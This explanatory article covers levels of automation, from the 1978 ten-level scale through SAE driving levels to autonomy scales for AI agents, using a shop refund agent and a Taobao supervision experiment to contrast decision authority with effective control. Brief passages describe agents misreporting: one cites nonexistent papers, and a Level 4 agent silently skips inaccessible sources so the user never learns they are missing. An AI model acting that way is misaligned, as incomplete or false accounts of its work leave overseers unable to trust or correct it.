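# Levels of Automation and the Division of Decision Authority Between People and AI

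## How a decision can be shared between a person and a machine

Levels of automation are scales that describe how much of a task a machine does and how much a person does. Engineers published the best-known scale, with ten levels, in 1978, and researchers have since written others for aircraft, cars and, from 2023, language models. The scales are part of a broader subject, the division of decision authority, which covers how people and computers working on the same task divide the work of gathering information, weighing it, making the choice and carrying it out.

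When a buyer asks for a $60 refund on a kettle that arrived cracked, the shop has to find the order, look at the photograph of the damage, compare the case with its policy, decide whether to pay, and send the money. The shop has a clerk and an *AI agent*, a system that uses a language model to take actions with software tools over several steps. The clerk and the agent could split the work in at least five ways.

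| Arrangement | Finds the facts | Recommends | Settles it | Sends the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search help | Agent | Nobody | Clerk | Clerk |
| Drafted answer | Agent | Agent | Clerk | Clerk |
| Approval | Agent | Agent | Clerk, by pressing a button | Agent |
| Veto | Agent | Agent | Agent, unless the clerk objects within an hour | Agent |
| Spending limit | Agent | Agent | Agent up to $100, clerk above that | Agent |

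The shop could claim under any of these arrangements that a person is in charge of refunds, but the clerk's job would differ a great deal. A clerk with search help reads the order and the buyer's message and forms a view, while a clerk who approves refunds reads the agent's summary next to a recommendation it has already made. If the agent overlooked an earlier refund on the same order, the summary will look sound, and only a clerk who opens the order separately will find the mistake. No clerk reviews the refund for a $60 kettle that falls under the spending limit. The only human decision in that case was a manager's choice of the limit, perhaps months earlier.

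Companies can move between these arrangements quickly. In early 2024 the Chinese shopping site Taobao gave its service workers an AI assistant that summarised the customer's problem and drafted a solution for the worker to send, according to Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*. A few months later the site was testing an agent that talked to customers itself while a worker supervised.

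### Approval, veto and the loop

The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines *automation* as a device or system independently doing something that a person used to do. The definition applies to single functions, so the shop can automate the search for the order and leave the payment to the clerk. Engineers use the term *function allocation* for choosing which parts go to the person and which to the machine. *Decision authority* is the recognised power to settle what will be done, including the power to approve, veto or override a proposal.

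Approval and veto differ in what happens when the person does nothing. Under approval, the machine waits until the person agrees, whereas under veto it acts unless the person objects in time. If the clerk who reviews an AI agent's proposed refunds goes home ill, the buyer has to wait under approval, but under veto the agent sends out every refund it proposes, right or wrong.

According to *Set up two-party approvals*, from the payments company Stripe, a refund that an AI agent starts with its own access key waits by default for a designated reviewer, and the request lapses if nobody approves it within 14 days. An administrator can limit the rule to refunds above a chosen amount, or delete it. The administrator therefore controls which refunds the reviewer sees, and this power may well matter more than the reviewer's power to approve them. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists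 large refunds among the actions that should trigger human oversight until confidence in the agent's reliability grows. Approval is then a temporary measure, and somebody has to judge when the agent is reliable enough to work without it.

The difference between requiring a person's approval and giving the person a veto depends on how carefully they read each request. If a clerk approves every request within two seconds, the same requests go through as if the clerk had a veto and never used it.

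Many writers on AI replace these terms with the metaphor of a loop, the cycle in which a system observes, chooses and acts. In the debate over autonomous weapons, a human is *in the loop* if the weapon cannot act until a person starts the action, *on the loop* if a person can abort it, and *out of the loop* if no person takes part. These roughly correspond to approval, veto and neither. Researchers on automated driving use the same words differently. Merat (2019) bases them on whether the driver physically controls the car and how far the driver monitors the situation. A clerk who holds a veto but has stopped looking at the screen would be out of the loop by that standard, but on the loop by the standard of the weapons debate. Business writers use "human in the loop" for both strict approval and loose supervision, so readers can learn little from the phrase alone about who can stop what.

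### From dividing tasks to trading control

The classic form of function allocation comes from a report on air traffic control by ten American psychologists. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) listed six abilities in which people surpassed the machines of the day and five in which machines surpassed people. People were better at detecting faint light and sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long-term memory, reasoning inductively and exercising judgment. Machines were better at fast and forceful responses, repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, deduction and calculation, and doing many things at once. Engineers later nicknamed such lists MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". Such a list compares two candidates for each function,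 so the natural way to use it is to give the whole function to the better one. It has no entry for a function that both perform together, or that passes from one to the other halfway through. The report was less rigid than its list. It sketched four possible roles for people, from none in a fully automatic system to primary control with machine aids, and cautioned that what machines might one day do could not be foreseen. Pattern perception and inductive reasoning no longer look like safe entries on the human side of the list.

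In 1978, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were working on mechanical arms that an operator could steer from the surface, at depths dangerous to divers. They distinguished sharing control from trading it. A person and a computer *share* control when both work on the same task at the same time. The computer may reduce the person's effort or extend what the person can do. They *trade* control when one hands a task to the other, and the computer may then serve as a backup or replace the person. For example, a clerk and an AI agent share control when they write a reply to a customer together. If the clerk lets the agent run the conversation and steps in when it goes wrong, they trade control.

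The group's experimental arm let an operator trade control with a computer. The operator could record the positions and commands for taking a nut off a bolt, start the whole routine with one button, and take control back by pulling the control stick or pressing a stop button. At that moment the arm and the operator's control handle could be in different positions, so the software needed a separate transition state to deal with the mismatch. The engineers called the overall scheme *supervisory control*, in which a person sets goals, monitors a computer while it acts by itself for limited periods, and steps in or reprograms it from time to time.

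*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a randomised experiment with supervisory control that Alibaba ran on its site Taobao in August 2024, covering 647 service workers and 680,676 chats. For 302 of the workers, an agent handled a small set of standardised requests. The worker could watch these chats and take over, and a monitoring algorithm called the worker in when it detected trouble. The other 345 workers handled every chat themselves. The agent took on 11,069 chats, which ended in four ways. The changes below are relative to similar chats that a person handled throughout.

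| How the chat went | Share of chats | Duration | Repeat contact within a week | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm called the worker because the request was too hard | 44.1% | +19.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Algorithm called the worker because the customer was frustrated or doubtful | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6 percentage points | −0.93 |
| Worker stepped in unprompted | 12.3% | +9.5% | −3.2 percentage points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
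| Agent finished alone | 35.0% | −64.6% | No clear change | −0.86 |

Workers rescued the chats that were only too hard for the agent, though this took some extra time. They mostly failed to rescue chats with frustrated customers. After alerts about frustration, they replied more slowly, wrote fewer messages and took less initiative in looking for a solution than after other handovers. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the alerts' timing, since they tended to come late in the chat, when the customer was already upset and the worker may have thought the case was beyond repair.

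That explanation is plausible, but the experiment only partly supports it. The researchers randomised which workers had an agent, but not which customers grew frustrated. They matched chats on twelve characteristics of the chat, the customer and the worker, but a customer who would have been angry with anyone could still be matched with a calm one. Some of the 0.93-point drop therefore probably reflects the customers rather than the late intervention. Comparing all standardised requests, however they ended, avoids this problem. In that comparison, ratings fell by 0.41 points, chats took 16.8% less time, and customers came back about as often as before. Ratings for the requests that workers still handled from start to finish rose slightly, by 0.09 points, apparently because the workers had more attention to give them.

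### Authority and effective control

Every chat that the Taobao agent handled had a designated worker who could take it over and remained responsible for completing it, so the workers had decision authority over every chat. A person can have this authority without *effective control*, which is the ability, shown in practice, to notice when the machine is wrong and change the outcome.

Suppose the shop's agent proposes 1,000 refunds in a month, 40 of them mistakes, and the clerk has to approve or reject each one. The clerk rejects 30, of which 6 are mistakes and 24 are sound refunds. The clerk has therefore caught 15% of the agent's errors, approved the other 34, and denied refunds to 24 customers with fair claims. In a log of approvals and rejections, the 30 rejections would look like diligence. To find out how many errors the clerk missed, somebody also has to establish which refunds were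 mistakes.

Sometimes the clerk cannot check the agent's recommendation properly, for example because they have no access to the order history or only ten seconds for each case. Even a clerk who is able to check may not do so. Psychologists use the term *automation bias* for following a machine's output without enough checking. The clerk may approve a refund that the agent wrongly recommended, or miss a fraudulent claim because the agent failed to flag it.

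Amazon Web Services warns people who build agents that sending every action to a human produces "rubber-stamp approvals" (*AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*). It recommends pausing the agent only for high-risk operations and giving the reviewer enough context to judge them. This is a vendor's advice, not a measured result, and its drawback is that no reviewer will see errors in actions rated low-risk.

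Fitts and colleagues raised this worry long before the software existed. They considered monitoring one of the worst kinds of work for keeping a person alert, because people with little to do become bored and inattentive. They also argued that a controller could not take over intelligently in an emergency without first following the traffic for a short time. They proposed having machines monitor people instead. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee behind their report, conceded in the foreword that others might dispute the premise, and wanted research to settle it.

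Philosophers and lawyers ask how much control a person needs to remain responsible, a standard they call meaningful human control. Any answer depends on whether the person catches the machine's errors and changes the outcome. Simulator studies can test this under known conditions because the experimenter chooses when the automation fails. Experiments with AI advice can show whether people reject a recommendation that the researcher knows to be wrong. Experiments with agents can show whether people stop a harmful action when the agent requests approval for that one action (a permission prompt). Trials in hospitals and courts study working professionals making decisions with real stakes, although the right answer is often harder to establish there. Usage records show how often people approve, interrupt or hand over in daily work, but usually not whether they were right to. Accident investigators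 can reconstruct in detail how control failed in a particular case, but they can't tell from it how often control succeeds.

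## The ten-level scale and the four-stage model

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, two of the MIT engineers who distinguished sharing control from trading it, published the ten-level scale the same year in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). The scale was a small part of the 188-page report, which reviewed what engineers then knew about operating undersea vehicles from a distance, including their arms, sensors, software and operators. Most later writers quote the scale in different wording, from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). The construction industry's online encyclopedia Designing Buildings still paraphrases the 1978 wording.

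| Level | 1978 report | 2000 paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does everything up to handing the job to the computer to carry out | The computer gives no help |
| 2 | The computer helps to work out the options | The computer lists all the options |
| 3 | The computer also makes a suggestion, which the person can ignore | The computer cuts the list to a few |
| 4 | The computer picks an action and the person decides whether to do it | The computer recommends one option |
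| 5 | The computer picks an action and carries it out if the person approves | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer picks an action and tells the person, who can still cancel it | The computer acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time |
| 7 | The computer acts and always reports what it did | The same |
| 8 | The computer acts and reports only if the person asks | The same |
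| 9 | The computer acts when told to, and reports only if it decides the person should know | The computer acts and reports only if it decides to |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to report it | The computer decides everything and ignores the person |

In the 2000 wording, the computer generates options at level 2, narrows them at level 3 and recommends one at level 4, but it can't act at any of these levels. At level 5 it acts if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action in time. From level 7 on, the person has no veto, and the levels differ mainly in what the person is told. The computer has to report its action afterwards at level 7, has to report only if asked at level 8, and decides for itself whether to report at level 9.

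These steps differ greatly in size. Moving from approval to veto means that the system acts, rather than waits, when the person says nothing. Narrowing a list of options can also matter more than it seems to, because a person who chooses freely from the short list will still miss the best option if it was left out.

The two versions differ most at the ends. At level 1 of the 1978 scale, a computer already carries out the person's decision. This suits an undersea arm, which people can move only through a machine, while the 2000 wording suits work that people can also do by hand. At level 9 of the 1978 scale, the computer does a job when told to, and at level 10 it decides whether the job needs doing. If the shop's AI agent pays refunds without asking anyone, it is at level 9 or below when it only handles customers' requests, and at level 10 when it searches old chats for unhappy customers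 and pays them unprompted. The 2000 wording loses this distinction, even though the power to start a task matters a good deal for software that runs all day.

A level number means little unless the writer says which scale it belongs to, and writers often mix the versions up. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) prints the 2000 wording in a table, where level 1 means no assistance, but its text describes the lowest levels as the 1978 report did, with a computer carrying out the decision. PetroWiki, the Society of Petroleum Engineers' encyclopedia, has a revised scale of eight levels in its article *Levels of automation*. Level 8 of that scale is full autonomy, whereas a computer at level 8 of either ten-level scale must still say what it did if asked.

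Even in the right version, one number covers several separate matters: who proposes an action, who can start or stop it, and who finds out about it. A computer that needs approval for every action is at level 5 whether it shows the person the options it rejected or hides them. The scale also has no level for a computer that can veto an action a person proposes. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, mentions car ignition locks that test the driver's breath for alcohol and train control systems that keep engineers from taking curves too fast, both of which have this power.

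Researchers can nevertheless use the scale to sort existing systems. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) applied it to software for exploring data through charts, where either the user or the software can take the initiative. The review found only five of the ten levels in use. Some systems acted once the user approved, and the most automated ones acted and then informed the user. One system was at two levels because it offered a set of options in one module and a single recommendation in another.

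### Four stages, each with its own level

In the shop's "search help" arrangement, the agent finds the order, the photograph and the policy, and the clerk decides alone. On the 2000 version of the scale, this would have to be level 1, where the computer gives no assistance, even though the agent has done most of the work. The ten levels describe choosing and acting fairly well, but they leave out gathering information.

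Parasuraman and colleagues dealt with this by dividing a task into four *stages of automation*: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. The stages follow a simple psychological model in which a person senses something, perceives it and holds it in working memory, decides, and responds. Each stage has its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic. With search help, the agent has a high level for acquisition and the lowest level for the other three stages. When the clerk lets it draft answers, the levels for analysis and decision selection rise, but the clerk still sends the money.

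A higher level means something different at each stage. In acquisition, a computer at a low level might only point a sensor where the operator wants it. At a higher level it sorts the incoming data and highlights what looks important, and at a still higher level it filters the data, so the operator never sees some of it. In analysis, a lower-level system projects a trend into the future, and a higher-level one combines several measurements into a single value. The ten-level scale applies mostly to decision selection. In the final stage, the level depends on how much of the physical or clerical work the machine does after the decision.

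Parasuraman and colleagues offered the model as an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. The designer first works out which stages the system could automate and picks a tentative level for each. The primary test is how that level would affect the people who use the system. It may reduce their mental workload, but it may also weaken their *situation awareness*, their knowledge of the system's current state and where it is heading. They may grow complacent about checking, or lose skills they no longer practise. If the likely effects are bad, the designer changes the level and evaluates it again.

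The designer applies the secondary tests only after that. The main ones are how reliable the automation is and how much harm its errors would do. Suppose a computer sets the landing order at an airport with 1,000 arrivals a day and gets it wrong once in 10,000 arrivals, or about once every ten days. If the mistake delays a flight by a few minutes, a controller hardly needs to check each choice. The same error rate would be intolerable for instructions meant to keep two aircraft from colliding. The risk depends on both the probability of an error and the harm it would do, so a very reliable system may still call for a low level of automation.

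The order of the tests matters because a designer who started with reliability could justify automating anything the machine does well, which is the logic of the list by Fitts and colleagues. In the procedure from 2000, a highly reliable machine can fail the primary test because of its effect on its operators. However, the procedure has no formula for weighing trade-offs, such as a lower workload against a loss of skill. Two careful designers could follow every step and choose different levels, so "objective" is rather too strong a word for it.

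### Air traffic control and the limit for risky decisions

The main worked example in the 2000 paper is air traffic control. Computers already collect radar data and the signals that aircraft send, and show controllers where each aircraft is. For analysis, one tool helped controllers handle two streams of traffic landing on converging runways. It projected the aircraft in one stream onto the approach path of the other, so controllers could see the spacing instead of imagining it. A computer could also predict conflicts between flight paths, propose a climb or a turn to avoid one, and send the instruction to the aircraft. In the final stage, once controllers had decided to pass an aircraft to the next sector of airspace, they could already do it with one keystroke.

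Parasuraman and colleagues recommended high levels of automation for acquiring and analysing information, as long as the automation was reliable. For selecting decisions, they recommended high levels only where the risk was low. For risky decisions they set the limit at level 4, where the computer may recommend one course of action but should not carry it out. If designers exceeded this limit, they should leave part of the final action to the controller, who would then have a last chance to notice a problem.

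At level 5, the controller could approve the computer's plan with one button and the computer would send the instruction, whereas at level 4 the controller has to give the instruction. Under the level 4 limit, the clerk in the shop could use an agent's drafted answer for a risky refund, but could not just press "approve". The permission prompts of many AI agents work at level 5, one level above what Parasuraman and colleagues recommended for risky decisions.

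The argument for the lower level is that people are more likely to notice that an action is wrong if they have to formulate it and carry it out themselves. But a clerk who copies the agent's draft and sends it without reading it has checked no more than one who presses a button. We need experiments to find out whether the extra work makes people more careful.

The opposite exception applies where people have no time to decide. Shneiderman points out that airbags, anti-lock brakes and pacemakers have to act at once, so they need extensive testing before use and monitoring afterwards. A person with a veto over such a system could not use it in time. High stakes are then a reason to give the machine more authority, although they would favour a low level of automation if the decision could wait a minute.

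SKYbrary, an aviation safety site, describes tools at levels 2 to 5 as only beginning to appear on air traffic controllers' workstations, many years after autopilots and flight management systems entered the cockpit. It also treats the long argument over whether people should stay in the loop as an argument over which level to use. Asking which level to use is better than asking a yes-or-no question, although the answer may still differ from one stage of the model to the next.

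### The driving levels and who must watch the road

The best-known levels of automation today are those for cars. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines six in its standard J3016, and the US road safety regulator has adopted them. Canellas and Haga (2020), in *Unsafe At Any Level*, quote its definition of Level 2 in full. At Level 2, the driver supervises the system at all times, steps in whenever safety requires it, decides when the system should be on or off, and takes over all of the driving immediately when necessary.

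| SAE level | Steering and speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over at the system's limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No Driving Automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1: Driver Assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver |
| 2: Partial Driving Automation | System | Driver | Driver, at once |
| 3: Conditional Driving Automation | System, in set conditions | System | Driver, when the system asks |
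| 4: High Driving Automation | System, in set conditions | System | System |
| 5: Full Driving Automation | System, wherever a person could drive | System | System |

The duty to monitor the road passes from the driver to the system between Level 2 and Level 3. The two levels may feel much the same to the driver, since the car steers, accelerates and brakes in both. In a Level 2 car, the driver has to notice problems without being prompted. The driver of a Level 3 car can stop watching the road but must respond when the system prompts them to take over. At Level 4, a system that reaches its limits must bring the car to safety by itself.

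SAE's levels do not correspond to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels, because the ten levels describe who authorises an action, while SAE's depend largely on who has to watch and be ready to take over. A Level 2 car adjusts its steering many times a second without asking for approval, which puts each small movement at about level 7 of the ten-level scale. The car is still low on the SAE scale because the driver must keep watching.

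*Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025), a paper on systems that people and machines control together, correctly states that Level 2, or partial automation, requires continuous human supervision. But confusion about Level 2 is easy to find. For example, a summary of the driving levels that Shneiderman reproduces describes a Level 2 driver as having both hands off the wheel and a foot off the pedal, without mentioning supervision.

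The manufacturer assigns the level. Canellas and Haga cite the standard's explanation that levels reflect the manufacturer's design intent and are not measurements. A car designed for Level 2 therefore stays at Level 2 even if most of its owners look at their phones while driving. They also note that one car can have several features at different levels, depending on the conditions, so drivers may have to keep track of their current duties.

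Canellas and Haga consider Level 2 a bad division of work. Engineers automate what they can and leave the rest to the driver. The rest is largely monitoring, which people do poorly for long periods. Canellas and Haga want the regulator to ask whether it should abandon the levels. SAE's answer, in effect, is that J3016 is a classification, which by its own terms "is not a specification and imposes no requirements". That is a fair defence of the definitions, because a standard can state a driver's duty accurately even when few drivers can fulfil it. It is a weaker defence of a regulator who uses the levels to decide what may go on the road, because the definition of Level 2 contains no test of whether drivers supervise.

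### Replacing a person or changing the work

The lists of what people and machines do best, which began with Fitts and colleagues, have drawn criticism for decades. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, reject every design method that starts with the question of who does what. Such methods rest on the assumption that a machine can take over one function without changing the rest of the work. In their view, automation transforms the work because people adapt their skills and routines to the machine.

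A clerk who used to judge refunds might have to learn which cases the agent tends to get wrong, write instructions for it, and explain its odd decisions to customers. A manager dividing up the clerk's old duties could not have assigned these tasks, because they did not exist yet. Dekker and Woods would rather ask how to make people and machines get along.

In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, Kaber (2019) describes a similar problem in driving. Drivers who leave minor hazards to the car get less practice, but must still take over for the hard ones. If their skills fade faster than engineers can automate the hard cases, automation may make those cases more dangerous. This argument is about what could happen and doesn't rest on a measured rate of skill loss. But it shows how a function can change even when nobody reassigns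 it, since the driver would still be assigned the hard cases but would be worse at handling them.

Parasuraman and colleagues already recognized this premise when they wrote in 2000 that automation changes human activity and can create new demands for coordination. For this reason, they made the effects on people their primary test. This answers only part of the objection, because a designer who asks how a proposed level will affect workload or skill still has to predict the new tasks before anybody has done them. Dekker and Woods have a strong case against choosing a design from a list of functions, but their case is much weaker against using the ten levels to record who has authority. Even after the clerk's job has changed, a level can still describe whether the agent can pay without the clerk's approval.

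Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich, who study teams of people and robots, think designers should concentrate on how the parties depend on each other rather than on allocation. In most joint work, each party depends on the other even during steps that only one of them performs. Their method, *coactive design*, therefore starts with a table of these dependencies. For each step, the designer records who could do it alone, who could do it more reliably with help, and who could provide that help. The designer then works out what each party must be able to see and predict about the other's work, and how each can direct the other.

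Two versions of the refund agent, both at level 5, show what this adds. One gives the clerk a summary and two buttons, "approve" and "reject". The other shows the photograph and any earlier refunds, marks uncertain facts, and lets the clerk correct them before it recommends anything. The clerk has the same decision authority in both versions, since the agent can't pay a refund without approval, but is much more likely to notice a missed refund in the second, and so to have effective control.

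This objection counts against the scale as a description, because the scale omits information needed to understand how the work goes. The objection doesn't make the scale's account of authority false. A shop that wrote down only the dependencies would still have to decide whether the agent can pay when the clerk says nothing. Kaber treats the two approaches as complementary. He would use levels early, to identify possible divisions of work, and coactive design later, to work out the details and test prototypes.

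### High automation with high human control

Shneiderman puts human control and computer automation on separate axes rather than at opposite ends of one line, and argues that a good design is often high on both. A surgical robot, for example, automates a great deal and lets the surgeon cut more precisely. Airbags are highly automated and give people little control, while playing the piano is the reverse. Clocks and mousetraps are low on both.

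Too much automation and too much human control can both be dangerous. Shneiderman's example of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers trusted an automatic system so much that they left it out of the pilots' manual. One of his remedies for excessive human control is the ignition lock. Unlike Johnson and his colleagues, he doesn't want designers to think of computers as teammates, but they all want designs that let people see and direct what the machine is doing.

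The four-stage model handles the surgical robot better than a single scale does. The surgeon decides where to cut and the robot turns the surgeon's movements into finer ones, so automation is high for carrying out the action and low for selecting it. Shneiderman knows about the four stages but thinks full automation remains their underlying goal. That view is hard to reconcile with the 2000 paper, which recommends a low level of automation for risky decisions even when a computer could do more.

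A single decision does involve a trade-off, because the refund either waits for the clerk or doesn't. Over a whole task, though, a person may gain control by giving some decisions away. A clerk who no longer handles routine refunds has more time to investigate suspicious ones and may catch more fraud. Shneiderman's argument therefore shows that a level doesn't measure a person's overall control and that level 10 shouldn't be a target. It doesn't refute the narrower claim that a computer that can act without approval has more authority over that action than one that can't.

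Sheridan himself had misgivings about how people used the scale. Shneiderman quotes him as writing in 2000 that readers had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. According to Canellas and Haga, Sheridan said in 2018 that the levels were never meant to prescribe designs, and he gave the car levels as a leading example of levels that do not suit their context. But readers had some reason to take the scale as advice, because the 2000 paper, which Sheridan co-wrote, was meant to provide a basis for deciding what to automate and included recommended levels.

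### Levels as a guide to design

Sheridan's remarks in 2018 were part of a wider argument. The *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* had devoted an issue to models of how people work with automation, and David Kaber, an industrial engineer, wrote the opening article. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, he discussed several criticisms of levels, including that they do not specify who is responsible for the outcome. Kaber wanted to keep levels but make them more detailed and add an account of how people respond to each. He sketched a version of SAE's Level 3 in which the driver does more of the navigation and monitoring.

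Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, replied that more detail would not help. In years of realistic simulator studies of complex industrial work, they had found that models based on levels predicted people's performance poorly. The 2014 meta-analysis that seemed to support such models drew mostly on laboratory studies of students. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that levels may predict performance in simple work of that kind. They doubt that anyone will ever collect enough data to predict it in a cockpit or a nuclear control room, and suspect that the concept of levels itself is at fault.

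They also describe two groups of practitioners who tried levels and gave them up. Several airlines began with policies that defined levels of cockpit automation as a strict hierarchy. After some experience, they concluded that no such hierarchy existed, because pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in many combinations. The airlines revised their policies to let pilots use whichever combination suited the situation.

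The other group worked in oil drilling. At a 2014 workshop of the Society of Petroleum Engineers, Clinton Chapman, a software architect at the drilling company Schlumberger, reviewed two scales of automation, including the one from 1978. He asked whether anybody in the room found the concept useful, and got no positive response. A technical group had been discussing it over five or six meetings. Jamieson, who was present, asked whether he had understood correctly, and Chapman told him that the concept was too abstract for designing drilling automation. The society's encyclopedia, PetroWiki, still presents the scale.

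The airlines' experience is stronger evidence than the workshop. The engineers at the workshop may have had no use for levels because they had never tried very hard to apply them. The airlines had written levels into their policies, trained pilots on them and then found a specific fault. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* defines a level as the set of actions that the automation can control, which makes the fault easy to see. If one set contains everything in another and something more, it is clearly the higher level. But a cockpit with only the autopilot on and a cockpit with only the automatic throttle on have different sets, and neither contains the other, so they have no proper order on a single scale, however detailed it is.

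Kaber had defended levels as handy and as the best thing researchers could offer designers until a replacement came along. Jamieson and Skraaning reject both reasons, arguing that a model that predicts poorly is not very handy and that the lack of an alternative doesn't make it any better. They add that levels draw attention away from questions designers face. In a highly automated nuclear plant, for instance, designers must decide whether operators should deal with many separate automated agents or with one that speaks for all of them, and whether one crew member should talk to the agent or everyone should hear the exchange. Jamieson and Skraaning found no useful guidance on either question in the research on levels.

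Jamieson and Skraaning's argument is strong against a table that matches each level to an expected result, but weaker against using levels to think of designs that a team can then build and test. They themselves say that the abstraction may not survive beyond the conceptual phase of design. In 2019 Kaber listed the older levels among the methods for that phase, so the two sides had come closer than the tone of their exchange suggests. Sheridan was more doubtful than Kaber about a science of allocation. EE World quotes Sheridan as saying that the design of large systems would remain mostly a matter of "experience, art, and iterative trial and error".

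### Wickens's defence

Christopher Wickens, who wrote the 2000 paper with Parasuraman and Sheridan, disagreed with Kaber. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017), he argued that a model of trade-offs could meet some of Kaber's concerns if researchers simplified it in some respects and elaborated it in others. The simplification combines stages and levels into one *degree of automation*, which rises when the machine takes on a later stage or a higher level within a stage. As the degree rises, people should perform better and have less work when the automation works normally, but cope worse when it fails. A designer can then weigh the everyday benefit against the harm from a rare failure.

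Suppose that a more automated refund system saves the shop $500 a month while it works, and that each undetected failure costs $10,000 more than it would have under the old system. The change pays only if such failures happen less than once every 20 months. A designer using the model has reason to look for both numbers, though the model doesn't supply them, and a trial in which nothing goes wrong will reveal only the saving. This reason to look for both seems to be the most useful part of Wickens's defence, and it doesn't depend on having exactly ten levels or four stages.

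The elaboration concerns abrupt changes in people's responses. According to Kaber's summary, Wickens accepts that these occur, so one step up in automation may matter far more than the next. This brings the model closer to the evidence, but the added exceptions also make it harder to apply to an untested system.

Combining stages and levels also brings back the problem the airlines had. Suppose system A collects and analyses all the information and leaves the choice to a person, while system B does little analysis but acts on simple rules unless somebody objects. A is more automated in the early stages and B in the later ones. Wickens's rule that later stages count for more would probably rank B higher. In less clear cases, somebody has to decide how much extra analysis equals a little extra authority to act, and the ranking depends on that decision.

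The objections differ in how much they rule out. The airlines' findings show that one level cannot describe a whole system, and the ignition lock shows that the ten levels omit a real kind of authority. The points about changed work, interdependence and weak prediction are mainly reasons not to choose a design by looking up a level. According to Kaber, Mary Cummings, who studies how people supervise automated systems, took much the same view, that levels are of no use for design beyond classifying systems.

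The scale works best for classifying one decision under stated conditions. The shop's spending limit has no single level, because the agent acts alone on a $60 refund but needs a clerk for a $150 one. Two entries would describe it correctly, one for refunds up to $100 and one for larger refunds.

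## Scales of autonomy for language models and AI agents

An AI agent may make dozens of decisions in one task and choose many of the steps itself, so it rarely fits a single level of the ten-level scale. Since 2023, researchers have written new scales for language models and agents. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) names five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers designed an agent to work without the user's involvement.

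They distinguish autonomy from *agency*, the capacity to act intentionally, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it is highly autonomous if it works through thousands of sums without consulting anyone.

### One request at five levels

Feng and colleagues illustrate all five levels with one request, from a user who wants to understand how generative AI has affected the US economy since OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. The agent can browse the web, run code and write documents. Its model, tools and computer are the same at every level, and only the user's role changes.

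At Level 1 the user is an *operator*, who plans the work and gets help from the agent. For example, the agent summarises reports on request, suggests queries when the user opens a search engine, and suggests code when the user starts to chart a dataset. The user must control the plan, and the agent may act only when the user invokes it or approves the action.

At Level 2 the user is a *collaborator*. The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it directly. In the example, the user gives the agent the reading but keeps the hypotheses and data analysis. When a paywall blocks an article, the agent reports the problem and the user decides to skip it. This level requires a way to pass control in both directions and a shared view of progress, so a user who notices the agent citing nonexistent papers can take over.

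A Level 3 user is a *consultant*. The agent plans and does most of the work, but asks for the user's expertise and preferences. In the example, the user wants to see the research questions before any data analysis begins. They may not be able to edit the plan themselves, so they tell the agent what to change and it rewrites the plan. This level requires an interface for detailed feedback, since "approve" and "reject" buttons would not be enough.

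At Level 4 the user is an *approver*. The agent shows its plan without inviting comments. It contacts the user only when it gets stuck, needs something like a password, or is about to take a consequential action, which the user must approve. The user must also be able to set the conditions under which the agent asks for approval. For example, before writing a report, the agent proposes a casual document in bullet points and waits for the user to confirm the format.

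At Level 5 the user is an *observer*, who can read a log of the agent's activity but can't redirect the agent. The agent delivers a finished report with its own data analysis and charts. The only required control is an emergency off switch.

Some decisions pass from the user to the agent between these levels without the user noticing. At Level 2, the user chose to skip the paywalled article. At Level 4, the agent ignores articles it can't open, and the user who approves the report's format may never learn that sources are missing. The name "approver" can also mislead, since a Level 4 agent asks for approval only occasionally. An agent that had to ask before every action would be much less autonomous.

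The user's role is also a poor guide to how much harm an agent could do. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) builds these five levels into a tool that companies can use to rate their agents. Levels 1 and 2 count as low risk, 3 and 4 as medium and 5 as high, but the tool also scores twelve other dimensions. In one of its illustrations, a system that only advises people is at Level 1 or 2 but is still in the highest risk tier because it handles regulated data.

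### Whether autonomy is a design choice

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult the user before each action, while a weaker one can work alone on simple, well-defined tasks.

Developers can lower an agent's autonomy however capable it is. For example, the payment software can block payments from the shop's agent until a clerk presses a button. Developers can also remove the button, even if the agent is bad. The middle levels are harder to choose at will, because an agent at those levels has to recognise when it should consult somebody. Feng and colleagues list this among their open questions.

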